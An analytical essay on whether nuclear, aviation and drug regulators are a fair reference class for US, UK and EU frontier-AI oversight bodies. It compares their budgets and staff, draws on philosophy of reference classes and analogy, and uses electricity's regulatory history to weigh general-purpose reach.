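# Are mature regulators of hazardous industries the right comparison for frontier AI?

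## The comparison and what it is used for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. People who want to judge how well governments oversee these frontier developers often compare that oversight with the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The regulators in those fields have legal power over industries whose failures can kill many people. In the United States, they are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government offices that test frontier models look tiny and weak beside them. Whether the comparison is fair is a question about reference classes, the sets of past cases from which people infer what to expect or demand in a new case. The answer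 also depends on what the comparison is used for.

### The older regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors and oversees them while they run. It also regulates fuel plants, radioactive materials in hospitals and laboratories, and the storage and transport of waste. Its staff write regulations, inspect plants, investigate incidents and take enforcement action, and a separate research office gives the agency its own technical expertise. Up to five commissioners run the agency, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, it had $971.5 million and the equivalent of 2,802 full-time staff in fiscal year 2026. Fees from the companies it licenses pay for most of its budget. The NRC requested $892.3 million for 2027 and expects to collect $756.2 million of that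 in fees.

Only the FAA's safety oversight and certification work is relevant to this comparison. Most of the agency's staff and money go to air traffic control, and another large share of the money goes to airport grants. According to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, safety oversight and certification receive $1.80 billion of the agency's $22.58 billion regular budget for 2026. The safety staff approve aircraft designs, factories, airlines, repair stations and pilots, and continue to inspect them afterwards. These staff numbered 7,477 in January 2026, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, and were responsible for 1,312 approved manufacturers, 7,066 air operator certificates and 308,793 aircraft. The FAA also relies on 8,452 "designees", outside people and organisations who carry out examinations and approvals on its behalf.

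A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has judged it safe and effective, mostly on the evidence of clinical trials that the company pays for. The FDA also inspects drug factories, watches for harm after approval, and can withdraw a product. It regulates food, medical devices and veterinary drugs as well, so only part of its budget goes to human medicines. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the whole agency's 2026 budget at over $6.9 billion, and the FDA has asked for $7.2 billion for 2027. The FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* allocates $2.50 billion and 6,929 full-time posts to human drugs, and another $601 million and 1,549 posts to biologics (vaccines, blood products and the like). User fees from industry cover $1.81 billion of the spending on human drugs.

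### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also evaluate foreign models and develop testing methods for others to use. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The article puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from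 a federal technology fund.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing and, according to Transformer, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI. Like CAISI, it lacks direct regulatory powers, but it seems to have influence. It works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

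Unlike the others, the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. It is a department of the European Commission and applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Because the office is a department, it does not submit a separate budget of the kind American agencies send to Congress.

The FAA and FDA figures below cover only the parts of those agencies that oversee aviation safety and medicines, respectively. The FDA row combines human drugs and biologics.

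| Body | Staff | Budget, 2026 | Multiple of CAISI's budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,802 | $971.5 million | about 65 | NRC |
| FAA, safety oversight and certification | 7,477 | $1.80 billion | about 120 | FAA, FAA |
| FDA, human drugs and biologics | 8,478 | $3.10 billion | about 207 | FDA |
| UK AISI | more than three times CAISI's | just under $90 million | almost 6 | Transformer |
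| CAISI | less than a third of UK AISI's | about $15 million | 1 | Transformer |

For 2027, the NRC requested $14.7 million to continue developing its rules for advanced reactors. This one preparatory task costs about as much as everything CAISI did in 2026.

The benchmark itself is changing, though. The NRC's request for 2027 is 8.1 percent below its 2026 budget and would leave it with 18.2 percent fewer posts than it had in 2018. When the commissioners presented the request to the Senate in May, some senators asked whether a smaller agency could keep up its standards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). CAISI's budget may grow, since the White House has requested $27 million for it in 2027. If Congress granted both requests in full, the NRC's budget would go from about 65 times CAISI's to about 33 times, and cuts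 at the NRC would account for roughly a tenth of that change.

### What makes a regulator mature

A mature regulator has settled legal powers, accepted measures of safety, tested procedures, and staff recruited and trained over decades. Size alone does not determine maturity. The NRC is generally regarded as mature, although it has well under half the staff of the FAA's safety arm.

A regulator's powers are settled when it and the companies both know what it can require and how to dispute a requirement. A nuclear operator can find every binding requirement in statutes, NRC regulations, its own licence or an NRC order, and the commission adjudicates disputes that come before it. Accepted measures of safety are a separate matter, since a regulator could have sweeping powers without them. An aircraft maker and an FAA engineer may disagree about whether a wing passes, but they judge it by the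 same published airworthiness standards. A drug company and an FDA reviewer likewise agree that a clinical trial is the kind of evidence that could settle their argument.

Procedures tell inspectors how to do their routine work, and a mature agency revises them when they fail. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. To meet recommendations that followed from the investigation, the FAA has redrafted its order on how inspectors oversee manufacturers and is trying out the draft before issuing a final version. As for staff, inspectors and safety engineers fill 64 percent of the operations-funded posts in the FAA's safety arm, and the agency forecasts how many it will need as far ahead as 2035. The NRC runs its own technical training centre in Tennessee.

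Meeting these tests does not guarantee good results. The FAA met every one of them when it certified the 737 MAX, and it is still carrying out reforms that Congress ordered after two of those aircraft crashed. But CAISI falls short of the tests in ways that a larger budget would not fix. No statute sets out its duties. In April 2026 the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reports.

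### Who draws the comparison

Frontier AI developers were among the first to draw the comparison. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI systems, with authority to inspect them and require audits. The same month Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The two proposals borrow from different institutions. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites across the world, but national bodies such as the NRC license reactors.

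Researchers soon took up the licensing idea. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that voluntary self-regulation by developers would probably not be enough. It considered two ways to strengthen it: a supervisory authority that could identify and punish breaches of safety standards, and a licence for deploying frontier models, potentially for developing them too. It also warned that such regimes would find it hard to avoid both overregulating and moving too slowly.

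The most direct recent version comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) notes that the United States already has an NRC, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and concludes that it needs an equivalent for AI at once. His sixteen design notes are openly tentative. He would give the commission power to investigate, make rules, require regular reports from AI companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

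### Three uses

These authors do not all use the comparison with older regulators for the same purpose. One use is to measure a shortfall in capacity, which covers an oversight body's staff, money, expertise, access to information and legal power. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, did this for CAISI in 2026, using UK AISI as one of its benchmarks instead of a hazardous-industry regulator. It listed the tasks that the administration had assigned to CAISI, estimated the people and computing power that each would take, and checked the results against staffing at similar organisations. It estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP also calculated that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does. The comparison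 with Britain alone therefore yields a shortfall of about $70 million or one of more than $800 million, depending on whether one counts tasks or shares of national spending. A comparison with the NRC involves the same choice, which is not visible in a bare ratio such as 65 to 1.

The comparison can also be used to choose an institutional design, as Sunstein does. The NRC began as an independent agency with several members, and the EPA as an executive agency under a single head. Sunstein prefers the NRC's pattern on both counts, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow the independence. He does not commit himself on whether the commission should license AI or be funded by AI companies. Licensing and industry funding are central to how the NRC works, so even a proposal that opens with the NRC may copy little of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced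 AI Reliability and Security*, a memo with figures from mid-2025, borrows even less, taking a single tool from aviation. It suggests that the government may need a system for reporting AI incidents, with power to compel evidence, much as the National Transportation Safety Board has for accidents.

The comparison's remaining use is to forecast how oversight will grow. The history of older industries can inform that forecast even for people who don't admire their regulators. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers warn that an AI catastrophe could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI made a similar forecast about oversight rather than the industry. He told Transformer that perhaps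 nothing will happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and interest in strengthening CAISI suddenly rises. He did not cite nuclear history, but it would be a natural place to test his guess.

The three uses need different evidence, so the comparison can work for any one of them and fail for the others. Measuring a shortfall requires evidence that the two bodies face work of similar difficulty and amount. Copying a design requires evidence that the same legal tools would catch the dangers of the new technology. A forecast requires only that the politics be similar. If an AI office needed a thousand technical staff and had fifty, it would be far too small by the NRC's standard, but licensing AI models one by one, as the NRC licenses reactors, might still be a poor use of the 950 additional staff. Size and legal powers already vary separately in practice, since UK AISI has almost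 six times CAISI's money but no more legal authority over developers.

In practice, people shift from one use of the comparison to another. For example, a speaker contrasts the NRC's budget with CAISI's and concludes that the country needs a licensing commission. The budgets are evidence about capacity, but they don't support that conclusion about design. IFP considered the same $15 million CAISI budget and asked for more money and staff, but no licensing power.

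## What makes a reference class apt

Comparing budgets requires first deciding which bodies belong together. CAISI resembles the NRC in that it looks for dangers that could kill many people. It is also a small technical office inside a measurement agency, a government body about three years old, and a tester that companies deal with voluntarily. Each description puts it in a different reference class and leads to different expectations, a problem that philosophers of probability have long debated.

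### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, drew the awkward consequence in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that different classes give different probabilities for the same event.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 22-year-old who drives an electric van is to have an accident next year. Of the 10,000 drivers in its records, 500 (5 percent) had an accident last year. Among the 1,000 drivers under 25, 120 (12 percent) had one, and among the 200 drivers of electric vans, 4 (2 percent) did. She belongs to all three classes, and each percentage is correct for its class.

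Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is young drivers of electric vans. The insurer has ten of them, and one had an accident, so the rate is 10 percent. One accident fewer would have made it zero, and one more would have made it 20 percent. A narrower class fits the case better but provides less evidence, and Reichenbach did not say how much evidence to give up for a better fit. If the insurer had no records of young van drivers, his advice would give it no way to choose between the rates of 12 percent and 2 percent.

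Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if probabilities are degrees of belief instead of frequencies. If people may believe whatever they like, their probabilities are a poor guide to action. If their beliefs must fit the evidence, they have to decide which evidence bears on the case, which raises the same problem. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. "The chance of an accident, given that the driver is under 25" has a definite value, and the problem arises only when someone drops the condition. This clears up the logic, but the insurer still has to choose which conditions to use when setting a premium.

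### Learning from similar cases

Choosing a reference class matters because people who ignore past cases often forecast badly. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned this. In the 1970s he convinced officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, a dean of education and expert in developing curricula. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked each member to estimate how long a finished draft would take. According to the study guide LitCharts, the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

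Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published Fox's answer in 1993, and the blog post *Major projects* (2013) quotes it. Fox said about 40 percent of the teams had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He judged their own team slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. Fox had known the other teams' record all along, but nobody had used it, because everyone was reasoning from the team's own plan and progress. Kahneman calls this the inside view, and he calls reasoning from the record of similar cases the outside view.

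Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the lesson into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects finished projects of the same type, records how far each one ran over its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to give the client the certainty it wants. For example, if 80% of past tram lines overran by 50% or less, a city that accepts a 20% risk of overspending adds 50% to its budget. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and examines its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The city council later commissioned the Oxford Global Project to make another reference class forecast for a tram extension.

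Transport planners have what reference class forecasting requires. Many lines have already been built, their costs can be compared, and the same causes seem to distort the forecasts each time, including two that Flyvbjerg names, optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Someone who compares CAISI with the NRC has only a handful of older regulators to draw on and no agreed measure of how well each one did, and it isn't known whether the same causes are at work in each case.

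### Reference class tennis

People who can choose the reference class can also choose the answer. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis" and gives an example from a debate about what would happen if an AI system began to improve itself. One participant put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrivals of farming and industry, and inferred that the economy would next start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would pick the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that forecasts of business as usual will look far too cautious. The event fits all three classes, and none of the three men could show that his was the right one.

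Yudkowsky accepts the method where it has a track record. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked about earlier essays, the students answered, correctly, that they usually finished one day before. A new essay is about as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other, and Yudkowsky thinks a good reference class has to meet this condition. Hanson replied beneath the post that he had never tried to cut off debate, and that the debate should turn on how well each side's abstractions are grounded. That seems right, and it means that a reference class needs an argument to support it.

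Yudkowsky's condition is hard to apply to hazardous-industry regulators because the industries they oversee already differ a good deal from one another. A reactor stays in one place for decades under continuous inspection, while a pill goes to millions of people on the strength of clinical trials. Whether a frontier model differs more from either of these than they differ from each other depends on which features count.

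Loose use of the term "outside view" adds to the confusion. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* entry treats it as another name for reference class forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the phrase to cover extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting claims that sound like science fiction, and plain intuition. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and he thought the rest gained credibility from experiments that had tested something else. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and asked only that people name the method they are using. One name he suggests is "analogy", which resembles a reference class but has fewer cases and looser similarities.

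The best entrants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments did well even though they could have put almost any political question in several reference classes. But they soon found out whether their forecasts were right, so they could learn which classes worked. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about AI oversight. The comparison between CAISI and the NRC is an analogy by Kokotajlo's definition, so it should be judged by the standards that philosophers apply to analogies.

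### When a difference matters

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out standards for arguments from analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She distinguished two kinds of relation in these arguments. "Horizontal" relations are the similarities between the familiar case and the new one. "Vertical" relations connect the features within each case to the result that the arguer cares about. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal and the new case to have every feature essential to them.

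Suppose a cat owner wonders whether the painkiller paracetamol, which people take safely, is safe for a cat. It does not matter that cats have tails and people do not. People can take an ordinary dose because an enzyme in their livers clears the drug. Cats have very little of that enzyme, so a human dose can kill them. This one difference outweighs the many similarities between cats and people because the drug's safety in people depends on the enzyme.

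The philosopher Paul Bartha made the requirements more explicit in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The arguer must first state how the known features of the familiar case lead to the result, then give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. If a difference between the cases removes something essential to that connection, it defeats the argument. Otherwise the argument can stand.

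For comparisons between regulators, these ideas reduce to three steps:

1. State what one is inferring from the older regulator, whether a shortfall in capacity, a design or a forecast.
2. Ask whether the difference affects whatever drives that result in the older case.
3. If it does, work out in which direction it moves the answer.

Unlike an aircraft, a model is software, and this difference matters if the inference is about how many staff an AI office needs. The FAA needs many inspectors partly because two aircraft of the same design wear differently. Copies of a model are identical, so an office that has tested one copy has learned about all of them, which reduces the number of staff it needs. But Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that removing its safeguards is easy and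 cheap. The FAA can ground an aircraft type when it discovers a fault, but an AI office would have to find more of the faults before release, which increases the number of staff it needs.

The same difference seriously weakens the case for copying a design that works by tracking physical material, unless the regulator tracks computer chips instead. It probably has little effect on a forecast that politicians will act after a frightening accident, since they would be reacting to the accident itself.

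People tend to skip the third step. A difference between AI and an older industry can mean that AI needs more oversight or less, but they assume it always means less. For example, they conclude that because AI is unlike nuclear power, AI oversight must need less than the NRC has. The second step is harder because it requires knowing what made the older regulators work, and there are few cases to learn from.

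### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

The most systematic look at how researchers draw such comparisons is a review by Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases, preprints and the web, followed up reference lists, and selected 43 works that explicitly draw on nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas:

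- the early development of a transformative technology, including the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model
- domestic safety regulation, where researchers study the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints.

Only the last area directly concerns the comparison with hazardous-industry regulators. Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. Papers in this area recommend, among other things, that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, that oversight cover a system's whole life, and that regulators have deep technical expertise of their own. They also tend to recommend adapting the nuclear model, for instance by letting private auditors check a company's governance while a public body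 evaluates the most dangerous capabilities.

Hatz's main finding is that much of this literature does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. Some authors borrow concepts from the nuclear field. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Other authors draw warnings from nuclear history. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Still others argue that because statesmen once discussed such radical plans, equally ambitious plans for AI deserve a hearing.

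Hatz is right about the concepts and the wider range of options. Borrowing a concept involves no claim about AI until someone applies it, and a forgotten proposal can be worth discussing even if it fails. Warnings seem different. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would react to a locked-in disadvantage much as the Soviet Union did, which is a claim of similarity. Hatz notes that the warning may instead be that a nuclear policy will not work for AI because the technologies differ, but even then someone has to show that the difference affects what made the policy work.

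Her selection also favours the analogy. She included works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, and left out those that make no recommendations or that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Researchers who think the analogy is a mistake are less likely to have written a paper that qualifies. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but much weaker evidence of how often their lessons are correct. None of the three functions can support a claim that CAISI has too few staff.

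Klyman and Piliero are among the critics Hatz answers. They list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons and judge that the differences matter more. Several of their differences do bear on their own question, which is whether governments could stop AI from spreading as they slowed the spread of the bomb. Nuclear engineers can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade. A model has no comparable line between its peaceful and harmful uses, since the system that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. (Their objection that AI is a general-purpose technology needs separate treatment.)

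Their list of differences does less to undermine a comparison with the NRC, which oversees civilian reactors. One difference they list is that private companies lead AI development, and they note that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. This separates AI from nuclear weapons but makes it more like American nuclear power, where companies run the reactors and the NRC licenses them. They also list that AI "isn't highly regulated", but anyone arguing for an AI regulator would agree and give that as the reason for having one.

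Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for RAND, uses nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering as analogues for AI. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them. Altman had suggested an IAEA for AI, while a joint statement published by Mozilla called for openness and broad access, much as the internet's designers had. Vermeer compares the four technologies on features that he thinks affect which kind of governance will work.

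| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field around 1975. Vermeer concludes that parts of nuclear governance may suit AI if it turns out to pose serious risks, require great resources and depend on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI poses minimal risks, the internet is a better model. If it is both dangerous and cheap to develop, Vermeer uses genetic engineering as the model and warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption, in which export rules failed to stop the software from spreading.

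Vermeer's method is close to the three-step test because he asks which features made each approach work. His best evidence is a comparison of two attempts at restraint in genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists called for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers widely observed it until they had agreed on safety guidelines. Four decades later scientists called for restraint in editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of edited babies. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow set of technical questions. The later dispute involved more people, more money and harder ethical disagreements. AI looks more like embryo editing on those features, and he notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause the training of large models. Two cases cannot prove his explanation, but they test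 it a little, which a single comparison with the NRC cannot do.

The report is a limited guide to domestic regulation. Its nuclear history is mostly about weapons and their spread, and the yes-or-no entries in its table leave out a lot of detail. Vermeer says the features are only a subset of those that matter.

### What is usual and what is adequate

Kahneman could learn from the other teams that a curriculum usually took eight years, but not how long a ministry should be willing to wait for one. The usual pace may have been far too slow.

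Judgments about regulators have the same gap between a descriptive reference class, which is evidence about what usually happens, and a normative benchmark, which is a standard for what is adequate. Suppose that ten new regulators each had between 20 and 60 staff after three years, most of them fewer than 50, and that testing frontier models properly takes 200. An AI office with 50 staff after three years would be larger than most of the ten but have only a quarter of the staff it needs.

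All the regulators in a reference class can fall short for the same reasons, such as tight budgets or industries that resist oversight. A clean record does not rule this out when disasters are rare. A weak regulator that allows an independent 1 percent chance of disaster each year still has about an 82 percent chance of getting through twenty years without one. A regulator that holds the annual risk to 0.1 percent has a 98 percent chance, so an observer would learn very little from twenty years without a disaster about which of the two was in charge.

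Mature regulators have this problem too. To use the NRC's staff of about 2,800 as a benchmark, one has to argue that this number is about right for the hazards of nuclear power, and the agency's own budget request would cut it. One can also estimate what an office needs from its tasks, as IFP did for CAISI. That estimate depends less on choosing the right comparison, but it takes its list of tasks from the administration. If the list omits something important, an office with all the money IFP asked for would still be inadequate.

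Forecasting how oversight will grow requires only a descriptive reference class, but judging whether oversight falls short, or choosing how to design it, requires a normative benchmark. People confuse the two. Some see that CAISI is far smaller than the NRC and predict that Congress will enlarge it. Others answer the complaint that CAISI is too small by saying that new agencies are usually small, which may be true but doesn't show that CAISI is large enough.

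## General-purpose reach

A general-purpose technology spreads into many industries, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible in the industries that adopt it. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. Frontier models seem to belong on the list, since the same model can write software, tutor a child and summarise a contract. Critics who doubt that older regulators are a good guide to AI often put this difference first. Their objection has four steps:

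1. A mature regulator judges a bounded product against the use its maker declares.
2. A general-purpose model has no declared use narrow enough to judge it against.
3. The regulator's methods, and much of its size, depend on there being one.
4. So neither the methods nor the size carries over to frontier AI.

### What a declared use does

A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States has to name its indication, meaning the condition and the patients it is for. The indication determines who joins the trials, which result counts as success and how much harm is acceptable. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer held up an application to sell thalidomide as a sedative, and the drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. The FDA could approve the same molecule in 1998 because it was judging a different use, treating a painful complication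 of leprosy, with strict controls to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

An aircraft maker declares an operating envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and weights within which the aircraft is safe to fly. Test pilots fly to the edges of the envelope, and the limits go into a flight manual that pilots must obey by law. This lets a limited test programme cover millions of later flights, because an aircraft that handles well at both ends of its speed range will usually handle well in between.

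Suppose a developer wrote a drug-style indication for a frontier model, such as "for finding and fixing weaknesses in the user's own software". Examiners could design a good trial for that use, but a model that can find a weakness in the user's software can also find it in a hospital's. If the developer instead wrote "for help with writing, research and programming", the label would be accurate, but no trial could cover all those uses. Changing the label would also not change the model's legal status in the EU, because the AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do many distinct tasks, however the developer markets it.

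*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes why a general-purpose model is harder to test than a system built for one task, such as screening job applicants. It is much harder to know what the model is supposed to do, to limit the tests to the inputs it will receive, and to get results that another team can reproduce.

An operating envelope looks more promising. A developer could declare that its model may work for at most eight hours without a human check, with no access to the open internet, and in groups of no more than a hundred copies, and could enforce those limits on its own servers. However, Wang and colleagues point out that small changes in prompting or further training can make a model behave very differently on similar tasks. Good test results at the edges of the envelope would therefore be weaker evidence about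 behavior in the middle than they are for an aircraft wing.

The older regulators also depend less on declared uses than the objection implies. American doctors may prescribe an approved medicine for conditions not on its label, and often do. The FAA's envelope limits how an aircraft flies but not what the flight is for, so the same aircraft can carry tourists or transplant organs. The NRC regulates radioactive material in cancer clinics and in factory gauges because it gives off radiation in both places.

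### The case against the nuclear framework

Klyman and Piliero list general-purpose reach as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons, but they do not think AI is beyond control. They note that both depend on scarce physical inputs. Advanced models require advanced chips, and the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power, so governments could restrict who builds the most advanced models. They see little hope of containing existing models, since many that are one generation behind the best are free to download. They recommend that governments focus on norms of conduct and require companies to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, as laboratories do for dangerous biological research.

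Horowitz and Kahn are more pessimistic about chips. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI lacks an "excludable" input, one whose owners can keep it from others. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, and Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel built on that fact. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate advanced chip production, but smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

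Excludability matters a great deal for stopping AI from spreading between countries. It matters less to a domestic regulator, which can inspect an American developer without controlling the world's supply of chips. But inspection achieves less when foreign developers can't be kept from the technology, because a careful developer at home offers little protection if a rival abroad releases an equally dangerous model.

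Both pairs of critics still see some mature regulators as useful models. Klyman and Piliero suggest learning from aviation, finance and medicines. Horowitz and Kahn recommend the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, over the nuclear regulators. The FDA is an odd choice given their emphasis on how general AI is, because it relies on declared uses more than the NRC does. Their main suggestion, that governments update existing bodies first, fits their argument better. They note that these bodies already govern nearly every activity in which someone might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing.

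### How electricity became safer

In TIME in 2024, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, made the best-known case for regulating uses of AI. He argued that a maker of electric motors cannot control whether a motor goes into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so regulation should apply to those products rather than to the motor. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it that September.

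Electricity is a good test of Ng's view because it was general-purpose and deadly. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) asks readers to imagine that a government in 1900 had set up a Department of Electricity to write rules for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring, from houses to toys. It concludes that the complexity would have doomed the department.

Fire insurers acted instead. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. The insurers wrote the first American wiring standard the same year. It had five rules, one of which required wires able to carry 50 percent more current than the connected equipment would draw. Clarke and Cooke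 (2022), in *The 'Old AI'*, report that insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. (Neither is a historian, and they warn that their draft may contain an important error.)

Testing came next. UL Standards & Engagement recounts that William Merrill inspected the electric lighting at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair for fire risks and later founded Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers paid for this work, and by 1898 the laboratory was publishing a list of approved devices. Meanwhile, the country had more than five competing safety standards, which PASS, a site on electrical safety, calls a nightmare for manufacturers and insurers. Engineers, insurers and other groups agreed on a single National Electrical Code in 1897. After overhead wires killed people in New York, the city forced power companies to bury the wires, and Clarke and Cooke write that many New Yorkers greeted the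 new year of 1890 by candle and gas light.

The Spectator is right that no single department ran all this, but it goes too far in saying there is no economy-wide electricity code. The National Electrical Code covers the wiring in houses, factories and theatres, and states and cities across the country have made it law. One code can cover them all because in all of them electricity does most of its damage by fire and shock. Although the rules were piecemeal, they were not light. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor quoted in Fortune (2024), called electricity probably the most regulated industry in American history.

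Steam has a similar history. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that regulators dealt with specific problems such as rail safety instead of imposing widespread controls. But they also regulated the boiler, the general-purpose part that corresponds to the motor in Ng's analogy of the motor and the blender. Congress required inspections of boilers on passenger steamboats in 1852, and early in the twentieth century states adopted common rules for boilers, whatever machinery they drove.

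Electrical safety improved because faults were frequent and mostly small. When a bad wire burned down a building, the insurer paid and the people who wrote the rules learned from the fire. The building's owner could also reduce the risk by fitting a fuse. Neither condition holds for the worst dangers of frontier AI. Engineered pandemics would do too much harm for regulators to learn from a series of them, and a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers cannot protect itself from a stranger who uses the same model to design a pathogen.

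A manufacturer can't control how buyers use Ng's motor, whereas a developer that runs a frontier model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. The motor is a better comparison for models that developers release openly.

### A few hazards instead of every use

A regulator could leave most uses of AI to other agencies and cover only a few severe hazards, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. CAISI's testing already focuses on dangerous abilities. SB 1047 drew a similar boundary by limiting the "critical harms" it addressed to those involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A regulator can have a narrow remit even if people disagree about how likely such harms are.

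Wang and colleagues think that a general-purpose model is usually a poor thing to regulate, but they allow an exception. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold:

- rules about uses are demonstrably impractical
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
- the benefits outweigh the harms.

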